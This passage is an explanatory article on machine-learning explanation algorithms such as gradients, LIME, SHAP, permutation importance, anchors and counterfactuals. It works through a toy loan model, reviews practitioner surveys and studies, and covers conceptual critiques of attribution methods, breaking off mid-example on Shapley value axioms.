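# What explanation algorithms for machine learning models are for, and how to choose among them

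## What explanation algorithms compute, and the purposes people give for them

A machine learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes the recorded features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a score or a label. An explanation algorithm takes a trained model and returns a small amount of information meant to help people understand it, such as a list of important features, a rule, or a similar case to which the model gives a different output. Interest in these algorithms grew as the most accurate models became too complicated to follow, and researchers have proposed dozens of them over the past decade.

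*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes nearly all explanation algorithms in one mathematical form. The algorithm takes a function *f*, often together with a dataset and one particular case *x*, and returns a short list of numbers. The paper compares this to taking a mean or a median, which reduces a large dataset to a single number. Any such summary discards most of the information in its input, and the algorithm's definition determines what is kept. Two algorithms can therefore return different results for the same model without either being wrong.

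### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose a bank scores applicants on two yes/no features, a steady job and savings, and lends to anyone who scores 40 or more.

| Steady job | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no (0) | no (0) | f(0,0) = 0 |
| yes (1) | no (0) | f(1,0) = 10 |
| no (0) | yes (1) | f(0,1) = 20 |
| yes (1) | yes (1) | f(1,1) = 50 |

A job adds 10 points for an applicant without savings and 30 points for an applicant with them. Anyone can read this from the table without an algorithm, because the table is the whole model. Lundberg and Lee remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a simple model is its own best explanation. Models whose decision rule a person can read directly, such as this table or a short decision tree, are called interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure that someone runs on a finished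 model. Allen, Gan and Zheng point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) that, in scientific uses, such an explanation can go wrong because the model fits the data badly or because the explanation doesn't accurately reflect the model.

People cannot read larger models partly because of their size. Human working memory holds around seven items. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network with 941 weights to predict law students' grades, and the image-recognition networks of that time had more than ten million weights. Even a linear formula becomes unreadable once hundreds of features contribute to it.

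The other reason is that the parts of a machine learning model have no separate meaning, whereas each parameter in a traditional scientific model stands for something, such as a growth rate. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that machine learning models represent a phenomenon only as a whole, so studying single components is a hopeless way to learn about it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also notes that network weights do not map clearly onto anything in the world. Most explanation algorithms therefore feed the model inputs and study its outputs instead of examining its weights.

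### Scores for features: gradients, LIME and SHAP

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction or in the model's performance. The simplest is the gradient, which consists of the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_j$ at the case being explained. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if one feature changed very slightly and the others stayed fixed. The formula $10x_1 + 20x_2 + 20x_1x_2$ reproduces the loan table, and for the applicant with both a job and savings its derivatives are 30 and 40. They add up to 70, more than the applicant's entire score, because derivatives measure sensitivity and don't divide the score among the features. The gradient also suits incomes or pixel values better than yes/no features, which can't change slightly.

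Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME starts from a description of the case that people can follow, for a text the list of words in it. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a handful of terms, to the complex model's outputs. In symbols, the explanation is

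$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $g$ is the simple model, $z'$ is the readable description of the altered copy $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ tell a reader which simple formula best imitates the model near this case.

The loan model has only four possible inputs, so the fit is easy to do by hand. For the applicant with both features, equal weights on all four inputs give coefficients of 20 for the job and 30 for the savings. The fitted formula gives this applicant 45 points, while the model gives 50. The coefficients depend on what the user counts as "near". If the weight on the most distant input, (0,0), shrinks towards zero, they rise towards 30 and 40.

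SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members according to what each adds. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the members and the model's output as the proceeds:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

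Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $j$ is added to those in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. A feature's SHAP value is therefore the average change in output from adding it, taken over every order of adding the features.

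With (0,0) as the baseline for the loan model, an unknown feature counts as "no". The applicant with both features can reach 50 points by two routes.

| Order of adding | Job adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| job first | 10 | 40 |
| savings first | 30 | 20 |
| average (SHAP value) | 20 | 30 |

The two values add up to 50. Twenty of those points arise only from the combination of the two features, and SHAP splits them equally between the features.

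Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature scores, only SHAP values have all three of the following properties. The scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and if a feature contributes more in a second model, its score there is no lower. They also showed that LIME's regression returns exactly the SHAP values under one particular choice of weights. The theorem leaves open the choice of $v$, which defines what it means for a feature to be unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to choices of this kind. If the baseline in the loan example moves to (1,0), an applicant with a job and no savings, the SHAP values become 0 and 40. They now describe what savings added for someone who already had a job.

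In practice the baseline is often a whole dataset, which can be used in two ways. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the dataset, regardless of the known ones. With one applicant of each kind in the data, the loan model's average score is 20, and the SHAP values of the applicant with both features are 12.5 and 17.5, which add up to the difference between 20 and that applicant's score of 50. The observational version takes the unknown features only from people who match the applicant on the known ones, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The two versions agree when the features are statistically independent, and otherwise they generally differ. Computing SHAP values exactly requires the value of $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually estimates them from a sample. For models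 built from decision trees, however, there is a fast exact method.

Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP for neural networks, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

From (0,0) it too gives 20 and 30 for the loan model, and it depends on the baseline in the same way.

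### Summaries of a whole model

Gradients, LIME and SHAP values are local explanations, which concern one prediction and may not hold for others. For example, in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", but a reader would be wrong to expect the same for "not good". Global explanations concern the model as a whole. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists two of them, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, among the most popular techniques.

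Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (large collections of decision trees), measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $y_i$ the true outcome and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ case $i$ with a shuffled value of feature $j$. Unlike SHAP values for a single prediction, this quantity depends on the true outcomes. A feature can move the score a great deal and still have an importance near zero on fresh data, if the movement does nothing for accuracy.

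Partial dependence, from Jerome Friedman in the same year, is the average prediction after setting one feature to a chosen value for everybody:

$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_i^{x,j}\bigr)$$

With one loan applicant of each of the four kinds, the average score is 10 if nobody has a job and 30 if everybody does. But a job adds 10 points for applicants without savings and 30 for applicants with savings, so the average rise of 20 matches none of the four. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each applicant, would show this difference.

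Both techniques create artificial cases. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men, so the result depends on how the model behaves on people who do not exist. Hooker and Mentch advise against shuffling when features depend on each other, and recommend alternatives such as retraining the model without the feature.

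### Rules, nearby cases and training examples

Some algorithms return statements about the decision where attributions return scores. An anchor is a rule that holds for the case at hand and nearly guarantees its label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define a rule $A$ as an anchor for $x$ if

$$E_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\bigr] \ge \tau, \qquad A(x) = 1$$

For a rule to be an anchor, at least a share $\tau$ of the altered cases $z$ that obey it must get the same label as $x$. Here $\tau$ is set at 0.95, and the preferred rule is the one that covers the most cases among those that qualify. In the loan model, "no steady job" is an anchor for a refusal, since savings alone earn only 20 points. An approval needs the longer rule "steady job and savings". For a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would turn out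 badly, one anchor was a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less. That rule does not show what the model predicts for people with higher scores.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the model would have classified differently. Wachter and colleagues have in mind sentences like this: you were refused because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got the loan. To find such an input $x'$ they solve

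$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pulls the model's output towards the desired result $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the real case $x$. The distance $d$ adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which favours answers that change only one or two features. For the law students, the algorithm returned the entrance-exam score that would have led to an average predicted grade. For one student labelled black in the data, it changed the exam score and also changed race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

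The loan applicant in the earlier example has 50 points, and the threshold is 40. Without the job the score falls to 20, and without the savings it falls to 10, so the bank refuses in both cases. The SHAP values are 20 for the job and 30 for the savings, even though both features are equally necessary for approval. If the threshold were 15, losing the savings would still lead to refusal but losing the job would not. The SHAP values would stay the same, because they are calculated from the score without using the threshold. If SHAP were applied to the yes/no decision instead, with the threshold at 40, each feature would get one half. Because an attribution of the score doesn't locate the decision boundary, as a counterfactual explanation does, even a correct attribution can mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed the outcome.

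Attribution to training examples measures how much each example affected a prediction. The effect of example $i$ on the prediction for $x$ is the difference between the model's output for $x$ and the output of a second model trained without $i$. Retraining once per example usually takes too much compute, so practical methods approximate this difference. They are useful for tasks such as finding the mislabelled records that produced a strange prediction.

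Researchers use two other tools to analyze the internal activity of neural networks. A probe is a small classifier that they train on this activity to test whether it can predict some property, such as the grammatical role of a word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activity as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each element.

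### Who wants explanations, and for what

Published lists of purposes overlap but differ slightly. Allen and colleagues include validation, debugging, accountability, data exploration and discovery. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects and sorts purposes by who acts on the explanation. Much of what follows uses that paper's running example, a system that predicts which police officers are most at risk of an incident such as unjustified force, so that the department can offer those officers training or change their duties.

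Before a model goes into use, its developers and the managers who must approve it want to know whether it works for sensible reasons, so they can accept it, reject it or choose another. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Counting words by group would have revealed the same pattern, but only to someone who thought to count header words.

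In debugging, a developer knows or suspects that a model has a fault and wants to find the cause and fix it. In the police example, investigators may rule an incident unjustified long after it took place. A model trained on the complete record can learn to use the later status of the case, which won't be available at the time of prediction. If an explanation ranks "case state" among the most important features, the developer can remove the field and retrain.

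Accountability involves people outside the development team. Regulators and senior officials decide whether an organisation may use a model and audit it afterwards, and they need features they can recognise. A ranking police officer would understand a high number of past investigations, but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". Accountability also involves the people affected by the decisions, whom *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) calls "imposed users". Wachter and colleagues list three aims for such a person: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better one.

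Scientists and analysts use models to explore data and make discoveries. An analyst may look for odd patterns before building anything further. A cancer researcher may rank genes by their importance to a model and test the top ones in the laboratory. The result is a hypothesis, and a wrong one leads to a wasted experiment or a false finding.

The remaining purpose is to support a person who makes decisions with the model's help, such as a doctor or a social worker. Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate the need with home inspections for lead. If 5% of homes contain a hazard, a model that is right about 30% of the homes it flags does far better than chance, but 70% of its flags are still false alarms. An inspector who could recognize the false alarms would avoid most of the visits to flagged homes. Explanations might help with this, and they might also help people choose what to do. For example,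 a pupil at risk of not graduating may be struggling with one course, bullying or transport, and each problem requires different help.

Many authors would add trust to this list of purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for LIME on it, distinguishing trust in one prediction from trust in a model. Davis and colleagues object that an explanation designed to raise trust may raise it even when the system is not good enough to justify it. They would measure whether people do a task better with the explanation than without it, and let trust develop from experience. Their objection is sound, because more trust helps only when the model is good enough to warrant it. Each purpose above already involves a task that can be used to measure whether the explanation helps.

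### Questions about the model and questions about the world

The purposes also differ in whether they concern the model or the world, meaning the process that produced the data. A refused applicant wants to know how the bank's model treats people, whether or not that model is wise. An economist who studies the same data wants to know whether savings make borrowers more likely to repay, and uses the model only as an instrument for answering that question. Fisher (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, notes that a feature can matter greatly to one accurate model and hardly at all to another. This is a serious problem for the economist, but not for the applicant, who faces one particular model. Fisher's remedy is to report the range of a feature's importance across all the well-performing models of a given class.

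Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the distinction also applies to the formula for SHAP values. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP values gave body mass index exactly zero credit, while observational SHAP values gave it some, because it correlates with features the model uses. The observational result is false as a description of the model's formula, but it correctly indicates that body mass index carries information about the prediction.

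They then tried both versions on two tasks. In the first, they ranked the features of Lending Club applicants by SHAP value and reset the top-ranked features, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is reset to its average. The second task used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The fitted model, a regression that keeps few features, tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the observational version gives some credit to the dropped genes. Switching to a regression that spreads weight over correlated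 genes had a similar effect without changing the SHAP version, so the choice of model matters as well as the choice of explanation.

Even the observational version measures association, not causation. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions describe causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state and which hold even less often. For the pupil at risk of not graduating, a high score for distance from school shows that the model's prediction relies on distance. A bus pass might still not help the pupil graduate, because distance may be standing in for family income or the quality of the nearest primary school.

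## How practitioners use explanation tools: surveys and interviews

The purposes in the previous section come mostly from researchers' lists. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had actually used explanation algorithms for. Each respondent described one recent project and could give several answers to a question. The survey appears in *Position*, which argues that the field should prioritize definitions and evaluation standards over new methods.

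| Question | Answers, as shares of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Goal of the explanations | understanding patterns in data 58.8%, enhancing trust 58.8%, debugging and improving the model 52.9%, complying with regulations 8.8% |
| Reason for choosing the method | easy to implement or well documented 52.9%, popular 47.1%, backed by rigorous research 29.4%, friendly interface for end users 23.5% |
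| Check on correctness | comparison with expert knowledge 44.1%, sanity checks 38.2%, quantitative metric 35.3%, user study 11.8%, no check 23.5% |

The sample is small and mostly academic, with 70.6% of respondents working at universities and 17.6% in industry. Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points. Even in a random sample of this size, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

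The most common method was feature attribution, which 70.6% used. Whether it suits the goal of understanding patterns in data depends on the version. Chen and colleagues found that the SHAP values that work best for questions about the model can be the wrong ones for questions about the world. Someone who picks a package because it is easy to install may just use the version it computes by default.

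The most popular check, comparing an explanation with an expert's expectations, also has a weakness. If an expert expects income to matter most in a loan model and the explanation puts postcode first, the comparison doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong or accurately describes a bad model. Five of the 34 respondents did no check and assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. People who do this are likely to miss a fault whenever the explanation fails to reveal it.

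Many respondents wanted more guidance. When asked about difficulties, 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose, 26.5% how to set its parameters, and 44.1% how to check the quality of the result. Respondents mentioned feature attribution 24 times, naming 16 different methods.

Researchers propose new explanation methods more often than they help people choose among them. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes/no questions about what each paper claimed. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of 12% matters little for the 77% figure, but it is as large as the two 11%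 figures, and 25 answers amount to only about one check per question. The sample also covers more than post-hoc explanation, since the language model classified half of the papers as mainly about interpretable models. The overall pattern is still believable, and the paper responds to it by proposing a five-point checklist for authors.

### Who receives the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about 30 people at some 20 companies and non-profit organisations about their use of local explanations, and with about 20 data scientists whose teams did not use explanations yet. Most of the 20 organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than a typical company.

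Explanations mostly stayed inside these organisations. The main recipients were machine learning engineers, who checked whether the important features made sense before a model went into use. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next largest group. Feature importance was the most common technique, usually as Shapley values. None of the interviewees had deployed a global explanation.

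The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to end users. Explanations often contradicted the domain experts, whose judgement most organisations treated as the standard of correctness, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations. An engineer can investigate such a contradiction, but it would only confuse a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a customer waited, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and explanations could expose private data. Bhatt and colleagues add that, more fundamentally, organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. In some of them, explainability had become a formality to satisfy senior management.

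Engineers are still the largest audience in the 2026 survey, where 61.8% of respondents had meant their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50.0% for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts. The two samples differ too much to show a trend. Only three people in the 2026 survey named compliance as a goal, whereas data scientists at financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that every model had to pass an internal audit before deployment, and that they hoped explanations would help with the audit.

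### How well data scientists read the output

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched data scientists use explanation tools on a task with known answers, rather than relying on people's own accounts of their work, as interviews do. They first asked six data scientists which problems they often met, then planted those problems in census data used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as careless handling of missing values might do, and this made the predictions jump at age 38.

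Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a dataset and a trained model. Five had SHAP plots for a model built from decision trees, and the other six had a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems that researchers had planted. Four noticed something odd about age, and only one noticed that the data listed the same employer under three names. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw a jump at age 38 and didn't know the reason for it, but decided that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Every participant had a tool, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems without one.

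Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw manipulated explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for deployment than the others did. About two thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

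Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score axis of a local explanation, and 54.6% did not understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Respondents who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding, although the two groups had different models as well as different plots. Respondents who were more confident in their understanding also tended to read the plots more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Those with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

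### What people do when methods disagree

A cautious user might compute a second explanation to check the first, but the two may conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

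The researchers turned these habits into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts only those shared features that hold the same position in both lists.

They applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For image recognition, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions of an image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, scored regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

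On criminal records, the gradient methods split into two groups that agreed poorly with each other. In one group, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In the other, Integrated Gradients agreed with Gradient × Input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value.

The loan model from the previous section suggests why. For an applicant with savings but no job, the gradient is 30 for the job and 20 for the savings, so it ranks the job first. Gradient × Input gives the job 0 and the savings 20, as do Integrated Gradients and SHAP with (0,0) as the baseline. The gradient and the other three methods therefore disagree about the top feature, although every number is correct. The gradient shows how strongly the score responds to a change in each feature, while the other methods show where the applicant's present 20 points came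 from. To settle the disagreement, a person has to decide which of the two they want to know.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in the pair, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input. They cited the method's theory or publication date for 33% of their choices, a match with their own intuition for 32%, and the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data for 23%.

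Fourteen participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of deciding. The other two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, which is only twelve people.

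### What has changed since

Later studies with other samples found the same methods most popular. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports answers from 118 firms. Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explanation method; 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP. More than half used three or more methods, though not necessarily on the same model, so disagreements like those in Krishna and colleagues' interviews could easily arise. Even with these tools, many firms did not fully understand their AI. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of it, largely because many models came from outside suppliers, and 34% reported a complete one.

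Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on explanations for language-processing models, ten of them in industry. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Like the respondents to the 2026 survey, many had trouble judging the quality of an explanation. They also reported that large language models were too large for their usual methods to be feasible. The interviews ended in September 2024, and the use of such models has spread much further since.

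The way organisations manage explanation work has changed more than their choice of tools. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners. In studies from before 2022, teams mostly improvised their explanations. For instance, the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) often devised their own methods because their employers provided no process. In studies since 2023, organisations more often set explicit goals for explainability, audit their models internally and assign staff to design explanations. This partly revises Bhatt and colleagues' finding that organisations did not know why they wanted explanations. The review lists misreading and mistrust of explanations as continuing problems, but at least one of the four studies it cites for this dates from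 2020, so it is weak evidence on whether people now read explanations more accurately.

### Whether users find the tools helpful

In the 2026 survey, 44.1% of respondents said that the explanation method had helped significantly with their goals, and 32.4% said that it had helped moderately. Only one person said it had not helped at all. By contrast, 11 of the 15 people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed called their current methods insufficient for their goals. These answers are compatible, because a tool can help its users without meeting all their needs.

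Moshkovitz and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the favourable result. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take the survey, and practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand, as Kaur and colleagues had observed. The main figures exclude nine further respondents who used only interpretable models. Seven of them reported significant help and two reported moderate help. These results are better than those for the post-hoc methods, but nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and their problems may have been easier.

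Surveys and interviews are good evidence of practitioners' habits and reasons, since people generally know which tool they used and why they picked it. They are much weaker evidence that the conclusions people drew were right. A developer who deletes a feature after looking at a SHAP plot may sincerely report that the plot helped, without learning whether that feature caused the problem. Checking this requires a task with a known answer and a comparison group that works without the explanation, as in trials that measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. Researchers who study industry practice seldom run such tests. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

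## When the output of an algorithm answers a question: the conceptual arguments

Few of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues surveyed could describe what the scores in a local explanation meant. Better training might help, but Bordt and colleagues argue that for many explanation algorithms, nobody has established which question the output answers, and they suspect that this is a deeper cause of the difficulty.

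Bordt and colleagues base their argument on a comparison between an explanation and a mean. A mean is a statistic of a dataset, and they call any rule that reduces a model to a few numbers a statistic of a function.

Error rates and measures of fairness fit this definition as well as SHAP values do, but so do useless numbers. In the loan model, for example, multiplying the score of an applicant with only savings by the score of an applicant with both features gives 20 × 50 = 1,000, which is also a statistic of the model.

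The number 1,000 lacks an interpretation. In the paper's terms, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Concepts such as "important" are informal, so no theorem can prove that a formula captures one, but there are other ways to argue that it does. One is convergence, where several independent attempts to formalize a concept turn out to be equivalent. This happened in the 1930s, when three very different definitions of what a procedure can compute turned out to describe exactly the same functions. Another is derivation, which starts from properties that any formalization should have and proves that only one formula has them all. Cox's theorem, for example, derives the rules of probability from conditions on rational degrees of belief.

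### Which explanations pass the test

Bordt and colleagues accept counterfactual explanations, which answer the question of what would have to change for the prediction to change, and anchors, which express the idea that similar cases should get the same label. Both also have clear limits. A counterfactual for one applicant does not show what another would need to change, and an anchor covers only the cases that satisfy its rule.

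Counterfactuals also differ from one algorithm to the next. The loan applicant with a job and savings would be refused after losing either, and the distance measure determines which loss counts as the smaller change. But both statements are true, and anyone who can run the model can check each with a single query. Even so, an explanation with a clear meaning may not be very informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any differentiable function, a counterfactual explanation is not informative about how the model behaves elsewhere.

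Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions fail the test. Attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but Krishna and colleagues found that different methods give very different answers for the same prediction. The methods therefore cannot all formalize the same concept.

This shows that "importance" has more than one meaning, but some attributions are still meaningful. A gradient can be clearly interpreted as a rate of change, and permutation importance as a loss of accuracy. SHAP values are a harder case because few people would naturally ask for an average over every order of adding the features.

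### What p-values teach about explanations

People misread even statistics that have a clear interpretation. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no effect, is true. Scientists often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and flag those with a p-value below 0.05. If they flag 80% of the working drugs and 5% of the others, they get 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the flagged drugs do nothing.

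Bordt and colleagues reason that if trained scientists make this mistake with a well-defined quantity, it is no surprise that users misread explanations whose meaning nobody has settled. A common error is to assume that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant. For the loan applicant with a job and savings, the SHAP value of the job is zero when the baseline is someone with a job but no savings, yet the bank would refuse this applicant without the job. The zero correctly shows that the job doesn't explain why this applicant scores higher than the baseline, but it doesn't show whether the applicant needs the job.

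Bordt and colleagues conclude that people should ask which specific questions they can answer by looking at a model, instead of whether the model is interpretable. A doctor can read from the curves of a generalized additive model whether it rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use. Bordt and colleagues would measure fairness and robustness directly, and use explanations only to find out why a model is unfair or not robust. They do not expect a single statistic to capture anything as broad as trust. They think most explanations will mainly help people with training in data science, except for counterfactuals, which anyone can understand.

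They also doubt that benchmarks can supply a missing interpretation. Statisticians don't benchmark the mean against the median, because they know what each one measures. This comparison is less convincing when the purpose is a well-defined task. If a developer wants to find mislabelled records, a test on data with known labelling errors will show which method finds more of them, even if nobody can say what the methods' scores mean.

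*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) agrees that explanations need statistical discipline but argues that describing a function is not enough. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, when BERT, a language network, has random weights, some patterns in its activity still correlate with whether a film review is positive. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized network and comparing the results. It also argues that descriptive statistics are not enough to support claims about what a component inside a network does, and that researchers need experiments that change the component.

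### Whether SHAP's axioms capture importance

Supporters of SHAP defend it by deriving it from properties they consider desirable. Lundberg and Lee showed that only SHAP values have three such properties, a result that relies on older theorems about Shapley values. Shapley's own theorem uses four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the total. |
| Symmetry | Two features that always add the same amount get the same score. |
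| Dummy | A feature that never adds anything gets zero. |
| Additivity | If two value functions are added together, so are the scores. |

Nobody disputes the proof that a single formula satisfies all four. The dispute is about whether the axioms describe importance.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, single out the additivity axiom. Without it, other formulas satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives nothing to features that never matter and divides the total equally among the rest. For the loan applicant with both features and a baseline of (0,0), this formula gives 25 points to each feature, while SHAP gives 20 to the job and 30 to the savings. Additivity constrains how explanations combine when two models are added together, and a bank that uses only one model has no obvious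 reason to care about that.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem largely avoids this objection because it replaces additivity with the condition that a feature's score must not fall from one model to another if its contributions do not. Suppose that in a second loan model savings alone earn 10 points instead of 20, and both features together earn 40 instead of 50. A job still adds 10 points without savings and 30 with them, but the equal split lowers its score from 25 to 20. SHAP gives the job 20 in both models. Anyone who wants a feature's score to depend only on what that feature adds has a good reason to prefer SHAP.

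A more damaging criticism is that the axioms govern only how to average the values $v(S)$, so they cannot justify one $v$ over another (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, *Beyond Shapley Values*, 2025). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how this affects the dummy axiom, with an example in which the model returns $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Both features equal 5 in one very rare case. In all other cases, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5.

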